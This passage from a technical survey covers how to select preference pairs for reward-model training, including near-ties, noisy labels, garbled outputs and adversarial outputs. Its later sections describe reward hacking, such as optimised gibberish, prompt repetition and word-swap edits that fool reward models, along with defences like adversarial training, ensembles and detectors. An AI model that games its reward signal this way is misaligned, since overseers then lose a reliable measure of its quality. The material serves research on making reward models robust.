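If 30% of the labels are flipped, a 0.9 probability that the better output wins becomes 0.66. The better output still wins more often, so a model with enough data can rank the pair correctly, but with less confidence. Shen and colleagues also found that the models' predictions moved towards 0.5 as they flipped more labels.

The noise matters more when there are few labels. In a theoretical result by Xu and colleagues, a label that is wrong with probability $\epsilon$ counts as $(1-2\epsilon)^2$ of a clean label. At an error rate of 30%, that is 0.16, so it takes about six noisy labels to replace a clean one. The loss might make little difference to a project with 100,000 comparisons, because extra data was already adding little.

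Flipping labels at random also adds less noise than a bad selector would collect. Suppose 30% of all labels are wrong and the errors fall mostly on near-ties. Random selection would collect labels with an error rate of about 30%, while a selector that seeks near-ties would collect labels with an error rate close to 50%, the point at which a label carries no information.

Shen and colleagues also compared random pairs with pairs whose outputs differed more in content. The dissimilar pairs often improved the smallest model's accuracy but made little difference for models with a billion parameters or more. However, similar wording is only a rough sign of a near-tie, because changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

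### The case for near-ties and the case for large differences

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that near-ties are the pairs most worth asking about. They represent each pair by a list of features and assume that the true score gap is a weighted sum of them. The aim is to find the better output in every pair. For each pair $z$, the method has an estimated gap $\hat g(z)$ and a margin of error $D(z)$, and it queries the pair with the greatest remaining uncertainty:

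$$\text{RU}(z) = D(z) - |\hat g(z)|$$

| Estimated gap | Margin of error | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

A rule based only on the margin of error would query the first pair, although its winner is already clear. Uncertainty sampling would rate the other two equally. A rule based on remaining uncertainty would query the third, which may be a near-tie and about which the method still has little information.

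Zhao and Jun's rule can need far fewer labels than asking about every pair almost equally often. Suppose one of $d$ unrelated pairs has a small true gap $\varepsilon$ and the rest have a gap of 1. Asking almost equally often takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, while Zhao and Jun's rule takes on the order of $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. For 100 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

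The proof assumes no exact ties and an independent label each time a pair is queried. It also treats every pair as equally important. In the example, 100 of the 200 labels go to the near-tie, and at a gap of 0.01 that pair alone would need 10,000. A reward model that misorders two almost equal outputs does little damage, so many projects would not want to pay for those labels.

On HH-RLHF, the rule was more accurate than random choice and four other methods over 50 runs. Ordinary uncertainty sampling was less accurate at first but came close to the rule by the end. Zhao and Jun trained only a simple linear scorer on features from a frozen language model, which is much easier than fine-tuning the whole model. Each pair also had only one stored label, so the assumption of fresh labels did not hold.

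Their artificial data contains something very close to collective outliers. Of the 100 pairs, 40 had small true gaps and shared one feature direction. Uncertainty sampling mostly selected pairs from this group and did much worse than every other method, including random selection. The experimental-design version of Zhao and Jun's approach did best. This shows that uncertainty sampling can get stuck on a group of similar near-ties, but not how often this happens in real preference data.

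A newer approach looks for pairs of answers that differ greatly in quality. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026), 30 open language models each answer the same prompt, which gives 435 possible pairs. An ensemble estimates the quality of each answer, with a margin of error. The selector then picks one pair per prompt for another language model to judge.

One of the two new rules, DeltaUCB, picks the pair of answers whose quality gap would be largest if both estimates were off in the direction that widens it. The other, DRTS, draws a plausible quality score at random for each answer and pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. The table compares both rules with random choice and three older rules after training on about 60,000 prompts. It shows the gain in percentage points over the starting model, both for a model trained with DPO and for a separate reward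 model.

| Rule | What it looks for | Average gain on four benchmarks | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any pair | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | Two good answers | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | A good answer and its closest rival | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | A good and a bad answer | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible difference | 12.0 | 33.9 |

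Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of less than 0.8 points on the benchmarks and 2 points on RewardBench 2 as noise. By that standard, InfoMax tied with random choice for reward models and did worse for DPO. DTS and MaxMinLCB did worse than random choice for both, because they often paired two strong answers, leaving little difference to learn from. DRTS and DeltaUCB beat random choice for both. DPO gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs than with 60,000 random pairs.

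More than half of the DPO advantage over random selection comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers. A language model also supplied all the training labels, by scoring each answer separately. Human annotators might make different mistakes on close pairs.

The information in the labels does not easily explain why large gaps work. When one answer is clearly better, the model can already predict the label, so uncertainty sampling and BALD would both rank the pair low. Melikidze and colleagues also tested a rule that uses no labels. It pairs answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. This gave the highest average gain for DPO, 13.7 points, but the worst reward model, with a gain of 10.0. DPO can apparently learn a great deal from a clear contrast between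 good and bad answers, even when the label is predictable. A reward model has to rank many kinds of answer, and pairs from the same two models give it little variety.

Oh and colleagues also selected for large gaps, but this did not help. One likely reason is that a single model wrote all of their candidates. The outputs for a prompt were therefore probably closer in quality than answers from 30 models of very different sizes, which would have left the selector fewer large gaps to find.

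## Garbled, off-distribution and adversarial outputs in reward-model data

Near-ties and pairs beyond a model's capacity consist of ordinary text. Preference data can also contain much stranger outputs, especially if they come from a language model that is still in training, because its outputs drift away from those the reward model has learned to judge. Three kinds matter for the choice of labels:

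- A garbled output has no coherent meaning. An example is a reply to a request for a short story that consists of repeated code fragments and words from several languages.
- An off-distribution output is unlike the reward model's training data but may make perfect sense. A sound legal opinion in Welsh would be off-distribution for a reward model that has seen only English small talk.
- An adversarial output is the result of a search for text that the reward model scores far too highly. For example, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found that a leading reward model could give high scores to answers that simply repeated the prompt.

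An output can belong to more than one kind. Garbled text is usually off-distribution, and an adversarial output can be garbled or perfectly readable.

### Four pairs and four questions

Annotators label pairs, so the effect of a strange output depends on the output it is paired with. For each pair, one can ask whether an uncertainty score selects it, whether annotators agree on the label, whether the reward model learns from that label, and whether what it learns matters for the outputs it will score later. The collective outliers in VQA wasted labels because the selection methods favoured them and the model did not learn from them.

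| Pair | Does uncertainty select it? | Do annotators agree? | Does the model learn from it? | Does the lesson matter later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled and fluent | Rarely | Yes | Yes, but a few labels are enough | Yes |
| Garbled and garbled | Yes | No, the choice is almost arbitrary | No | Hardly |
| Meaningful but unfamiliar | Often | Perhaps only experts do | Only if it has the capability | Yes, if such outputs keep appearing |
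| Adversarial and ordinary | Often not | Yes | Yes | Yes, a great deal |

The answers in the table are predictions based on how the scores work. If they are right, only pairs of garbled outputs reliably waste labels as the VQA outliers did. An unfamiliar pair wastes a label if the annotators cannot judge it or the model cannot learn what it requires. By contrast, labels for adversarial outputs are valuable, but the selector may never choose those outputs.

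### How reward models score gibberish

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) provides scores that can test three of the four rows. The researchers' main target was an eight-billion-parameter reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. They scored three kinds of reply to 100 prompts: reference answers by GPT-5, random gibberish, and gibberish from a language model trained to raise the target's score. The reference answers averaged 17.48 and the random gibberish −3.42. The two versions of the trained model's gibberish averaged 33.64 and 43.78.

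Under the Bradley-Terry model, the scores imply the following probabilities and entropies.

| Pair | Score gap | Probability that the higher-scoring output wins | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answer and random gibberish | 20.9 | Over 0.999999 | Almost 0 bits |
| Highest- and lowest-scoring of eight random gibberish replies | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.58 bits |
| Optimised gibberish and GPT-5 answer | 16.2 or 26.3 | Over 0.999999 | Almost 0 bits |

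These figures use average scores, so individual pairs will vary, but they match all three predictions in the table. Uncertainty sampling would almost never choose the pair of the GPT-5 answer and random gibberish. It would rank a pair of random gibberish replies far higher, since most pairs among the eight are even closer in score than the one shown. It would ignore the pair with optimised gibberish, although the reward model ranks that pair in the wrong order.

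However, a pair of garbled replies would not necessarily rank first for labeling. An ordinary near-tie can also have an entropy of up to 1 bit, so garbled pairs would compete with near-ties for the same labels.

### Are easy pairs redundant?

A reward model that already ranks garbled text far below fluent text seems to have little to learn from more such pairs. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, avoided easy comparisons for a similar reason. When building extra training pairs for a reward model, they took the bad answer from the stronger of two language models and the good answer from the weaker one because, they explain, the reward model could otherwise tell the two apart too easily. To get a bad answer from the stronger model, they gave it a slightly off-topic version of the prompt. Asking strong models for subtly wrong answers did not work.

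The remark comes without figures, and it concerns readable text. Garbled text should be easier still to recognise as bad.

Other evidence suggests that easy pairs can be useful. Bukharin's group tested an existing method, RRM, which adds pairs that include an answer taken at random from another prompt. The reward model they examined ranked such pairs correctly on all 128 test prompts, as judged by a stronger reward model. Even so, they found that RRM was quite a strong baseline when they trained language models against the resulting reward models. Perhaps many easy pairs together teach a reward model to check whether an answer fits its prompt, even though each pair adds little.

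Melikidze and colleagues also found that pairs with large differences in quality worked better. However, their worst reward model came from always pairing a large model's answer with a small model's, possibly because such pairs let it learn to recognise the stronger model instead of the better answer. The Nemotron-Cascade design removes this shortcut, because the stronger model writes the bad output.

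Easy pairs also need no annotator, because a program can generate an off-topic or garbled output, pair it with a good answer and assign the label. There is therefore no need to spend a labelling budget on them, though they may still be useful as training data.

### Two garbled outputs

When both responses in a pair are nonsense, the preference label should be close to random, which is one of the five causes of unlearnability. No published study appears to have measured how often annotators agree on such pairs. They might agree more often than expected if, for example, one response is much shorter or contains a few sensible words.

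Current practice limits the harm from pairs on which annotators disagree by discarding them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of human comparisons, leaves out pairs with an average preference near zero because they may add noise to reward-model training. One example is a pair on which two annotators slightly prefer one output and a third slightly prefers the other. The Nemotron-Cascade team discarded pairs that annotators had called about equal, cutting one set from 40,000 pairs to 36,000. Discarding these pairs protects the reward model but doesn't recover the time annotators spent on them. The selector also learns nothing from a discarded pair, so it may choose similar ones in the next round.

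Pairs in which both outputs are garbled are rare unless garbling is common. If 10% of outputs are garbled and pairing is random, only 1% of pairs contain two garbled outputs, while 18% contain exactly one. If 60% are garbled, the shares are 36% and 48%. Even 1% of a pool of 100,000 pairs is 1,000 pairs, enough to fill several batches. The share of pairs with two garbled outputs would be higher if garbling depended on the prompt, because both outputs for a difficult prompt would tend to be garbled.

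### What irrelevant items cost in image classification

In *Meta-Query-Net*, Park, Shin and colleagues (2022) measured the harm from useless items more directly by mixing photographs from irrelevant classes into the pool. In their ImageNet test, the model had to learn 50 classes, and the irrelevant images came from the other 950. Each of the ten rounds allowed 1,000 labels. An irrelevant image used up one label, and the annotator marked it as irrelevant so that the classifier did not train on it.

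The table shows the final accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. CCAL is an earlier method that gives most weight to avoiding irrelevant images.

| Noise ratio | Random | Least confidence | CCAL | Meta-Query-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62.7 | 63.6 | 61.7 | 65.4 |
| 20% | 60.1 | 62.6 | 60.7 | 63.1 |
| 40% | 54.0 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 57.0 |
| 60% | 48.2 | 45.0 | 51.2 | 54.1 |

Least confidence beat random choice when irrelevant images were scarce and lost to it when they were common, which fits the outlier explanation well. The crossover point differed across datasets. On CIFAR-10, a much easier set of images, least confidence still led random choice by a point at 40% irrelevant images and trailed it by 0.2 points at 60%. Core-set selection beat random choice at all four levels on ImageNet, so not every selector fails this way.

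Park and colleagues describe a conflict between purity, the share of relevant items in a batch, and informativeness, how much the classifier can learn from an item. Irrelevant images often look informative because they lack the features that distinguish the known classes. Avoiding all unusual images increases purity but leaves many easy images that teach the classifier little. This may be why CCAL did worse than least confidence at the two lower levels.

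Meta-Query-Net trains a small network to balance purity and informativeness by combining each image's two scores into a single ranking. After each round, the annotators' answers show which chosen images were relevant, and the classifier's loss on the relevant ones shows how informative they were. These results train the network for the next round, so it needs no separate labelled data. To prevent overfitting, the method always ranks one image above another if it is better on both scores. Without this constraint, final accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 6 to 8 points.

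The learned balance gave more weight to purity in early rounds and in pools with many irrelevant images. In later rounds it shifted towards informativeness, because the classifier already had enough ordinary examples.

The time annotators spend on irrelevant items also matters. On CIFAR-10 with a noise ratio of 40%, Park and colleagues varied how much of the labeling budget an irrelevant image used, from half as much as a normal label to four times as much. Accuracy fell from 91.1% to 80.1% with least-confidence sampling and from 92.5% to 87.4% with Meta-Query-Net. A pair of garbled outputs could take little time if the annotator may skip it at once, or a lot if the instructions demand a careful choice.

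A garbled output paired with a good answer can still teach a reward model something. A pair of two garbled outputs is more like an irrelevant photograph, such as a picture of a horse when the task is to tell cats from dogs. Removing every pair with a garbled output would therefore be too strict, and would also remove optimised gibberish, the most important kind of example for training the reward model.

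Some garbled outputs can be penalized without reward-model data. During reinforcement learning, Nemotron-Cascade used a fixed rule for answers to English prompts that contained words from other languages. Each such answer received the lowest score in its batch minus 10, regardless of its reward-model score.

### Unfamiliar outputs and the stronger judge

Uncertainty can identify unfamiliar pairs if the score measures distance from the training data instead of closeness to a coin flip. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a model that reads both outputs together and predicts which one people prefer. They used the 6,766 training pairs of HelpSteer2-Preference. For a pair with a list of internal features $\phi$, their uncertainty score is

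$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^{\top}$$

where the sum runs over the training pairs, $p_i$ is the predicted probability for pair $i$, and $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are constants. The score is close to 1 for pairs whose features resemble those of many training pairs, and it rises for unfamiliar ones.

Average uncertainty was higher on two test sets, RewardBench and RM-Bench, than on HelpSteer2-Preference, and accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. The higher uncertainty may not come from unfamiliarity alone, because RM-Bench is deliberately difficult. Its pairs can combine a small difference in content with a misleading difference in style. None of the test sets consists of garbled text, so the result applies to readable outputs.

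Xu and colleagues then sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and kept the smaller model's predictions for the rest. For comparison, they sent the same number of pairs chosen at random.

| Test set | Share sent to the judge | No judge (%) | Random pairs sent (%) | Uncertain pairs sent (%) | Judge on all pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 87.3 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
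| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 68.0 | 77.1 | 81.9 | 88.1 |

Uncertain pairs were therefore a better use of the judge than random ones. On the mathematics part of RM-Bench, the judge was right 95.7% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the smaller model. These pairs have clear answers for a sufficiently expert judge, so the smaller model's errors there are not due to arbitrary labels.

The gain was small in language models trained with these preferences. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, the win rate was 29.8% when the most uncertain 18% of pairs went to the judge, 28.5% when a similar number of random pairs did, and 28.1% without the judge. On another test, MT-Bench, random routing matched or slightly beat uncertainty routing at one of the three thresholds.

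This experiment only partly resolves the question about labels, because Xu and colleagues did not train the smaller model on the judge's answers. An expert's verdict corrects the pair it is given for, whether or not the smaller model could learn from it. If the smaller model can't do the mathematics, thousands of correct verdicts may not help it with the next problem, and the selector would waste labels much as it did in VQA.

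The formula suggests that this score would not keep selecting pairs in which both outputs are garbled. The labels do not appear in $\Sigma$, so even an arbitrary label reduces uncertainty about similar pairs. Suppose all garbled pairs share one feature of length 1, $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are both 1, and the model gives each pair a probability of 0.5. The score starts at 1.41, falls to 1.12 after 12 labels and reaches 1.05 after 36. The selector would soon choose other pairs, even though the model had learned nothing from the garbled ones.

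Pairs with an obvious winner have the opposite problem. If the model gives the fluent output a 0.99 probability of winning, each label adds only 0.0099 to the sum, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip. After 12 labels the score has fallen only to 1.38. A selector using this score could therefore keep choosing redundant pairs of garbled and fluent text that an entropy-based selector would skip. In practice, garbled outputs may not share a feature, and each new one might look unfamiliar in a different way.

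Nemotron-Cascade reports that prompts unlike those in the reward model's data often made reinforcement learning unstable or caused it to collapse, because the rewards were misleading. The team therefore used only prompts from the reward model's dataset. They also found that larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, handled unfamiliar outputs better. A project that cannot avoid unfamiliar prompts can instead buy labels for unfamiliar pairs.

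### Adversarial outputs and confident mistakes

One version of Zhang and colleagues' optimised gibberish outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt in 97.6% of 800 replies, and the other version did so in all 800. Random gibberish never did. The reward model therefore scores the particular patterns found by the search too highly, rather than nonsense in general. Against a second reward model, built on Qwen3-8B, the success rates were 97.9% and 92.9%.

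Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a detector could catch these outputs or whether retraining would fix the fault. They leave adversarial training to future work.

Since a single model's entropy is almost 0 on such pairs, the obvious alternative is to look for disagreement with a second model that has different faults. Bukharin and colleagues built their method on this idea. It creates adversarial outputs instead of waiting for them to appear in a pool:

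1. They choose a target reward model with score $R_1$ and a second reward model with score $R_2$.
2. They train a language model to write answers that make $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ as large as possible, while keeping $R_1$ above the average score of ordinary answers to the same prompt.
3. They keep the answers for which this difference is far larger than it is for ordinary answers.
4. They pair each one with an ordinary answer that scores above average, and label the ordinary answer as better without asking an annotator.
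5. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.

The labels are assumptions, but human judges supported most of them. In tests on three leading reward models, people agreed that the adversarial output was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of sampled pairs, with about 50 samples behind each figure. These results support the prediction that people can usually label such pairs, though they do not measure agreement between annotators.

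Searching for plain disagreement between the two models would have worked much less well. The constant $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12, so the search mostly looked for answers to which the second model gave very low scores. In a test with a stronger reward model as the judge, 92.9% of the outputs met a strict standard: the target scored them above average and the judge scored them far below. When Bukharin and colleagues weighted the two models equally, only 16.4% met it. Without the minimum for $R_1$, none did, because nothing steered the search toward answers that the target scored highly.

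Ranking ordinary outputs by disagreement would also do little to identify the bad ones. The correlation between disagreement and the stronger model's score was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for adversarial ones.

Training the reward model on the new pairs clearly improved stability. Language models trained against it kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary reward model. In the controlled experiments, their peak quality was only slightly higher. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, also rose only slightly, from 83.3% with ordinary training to 84.0%.

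Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar to one another. The search stopped succeeding after two rounds, and further rounds brought little benefit, though the reward model may still have had faults that this search could no longer find. Two rounds of the full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training.

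The results support the prediction that labels on adversarial outputs are learnable and valuable. They do not show that an ordinary active learner would find these outputs, because the method relied on a deliberate search for them.

### Errors that every model shares

The method also fails when both reward models give a bad output a high score, a limit that Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no clever use of disagreement can remove it. Suppose each of $J$ reward models gives an output its true quality plus an error. If the errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, then

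$$\text{variance of the mean error} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right), \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

where disagreement is the variance of the scores within the ensemble.

| Correlation between the errors of five models | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 σ² | 0.80 σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.92 σ² | 0.08 σ² |

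A reward-model ensemble can be wrong even when its members agree. If five reward models all score an answer at 40, its quality may really be 40, or it may be 0 with the same error of 40 in every model. The scores are the same in both cases, so only outside evidence, such as a person's judgement, can distinguish them.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models but did not end it, because some faults appeared in every member. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, so a selector based on disagreement is more likely to expose a fault if its members were pretrained separately.

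A project can rely less on disagreement between models by sending annotators some high-scoring outputs even when all the models are confident. Thompson sampling favours high scores in this way. Gleave and Irving found it no better than random selection, but their pool contained no outputs from a search for faults.

### Does one lesson cover other attacks?

A labelled adversarial output is more useful if training on it also protects against different ones. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested whether this happens in three-billion-parameter reward models in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. The training examples needed no annotators because they followed the rule that a damaged copy of an answer should not outscore the original.

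The first three columns of results show how often up to 512 rounds of small edits made a rejected answer outscore the preferred one. The last column shows how often inserting an unrelated sentence into a good answer raised its score.

| Extra training | Random typing and word changes (%) | Word swaps guided by the model's gradients (%) | Plausible word swaps (%) | Unrelated sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
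| None | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Unrelated sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Four methods combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

Training on unrelated sentences almost eliminated that fault but left the reward model easy to fool with word swaps. Training on word swaps barely helped with unrelated sentences. The combined training worked best overall. Plausible word swaps still succeeded 97% of the time, but they took 83 edits on average instead of 49. The generous limit on edits makes all the success rates high, so the differences between rows matter more than the absolute figures.

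The stronger reward models also helped in reinforcement learning. With the combined training at medium strength, a language-model judge preferred the resulting eight-billion-parameter model in 46.3% of comparisons and the model trained with an ordinary reward model in 42.6%, with the rest tied. The gain was modest but statistically significant.

Detection without retraining may also be possible. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) trains a small classifier on a reward model's internal features to recognise edits that reverse its preference. The edits include paraphrases and added phrases, such as a claim that the answer is safe. The classifier worked much better when a sparse autoencoder first broke the model's internal activity into many separate components than when it used the raw activity. Such a detector could send annotators confident mistakes that entropy-based selection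 would skip. However, it learns from known edits, and the paper's tests cover readable text, not gibberish.

### The missing dataset map

No published study appears to have drawn a dataset map of preference data that marks garbled, unfamiliar and adversarial outputs. The closest work covers ordinary comparisons without sorting them into these categories. It includes the ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF and Qi and colleagues' selection of pairs by reward gap.

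A direct test would add known garbled, off-distribution and adversarial pairs to an ordinary pool and compare uncertainty sampling with random selection at the same budget. It would count how many pairs of each kind uncertainty sampling selected, then repeat the comparison with one kind removed at a time. Several annotators would need to label the garbled pairs, because whether annotators agree on them is the least certain part of the argument.

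The map should separate these kinds of pairs. Pairs with one garbled and one fluent output should lie in the easy-to-learn corner. Pairs with two garbled outputs should lie near a true-label confidence of 0.5 with low variability, like near-ties, unless the reward model memorises their labels. Unfamiliar pairs could fall anywhere, depending on what the model can learn. If training continues from the fooled reward model, adversarial pairs should start with a very low probability for the correct label, which should then rise quickly. This would put them in the ambiguous region rather than the hard-to-learn one.
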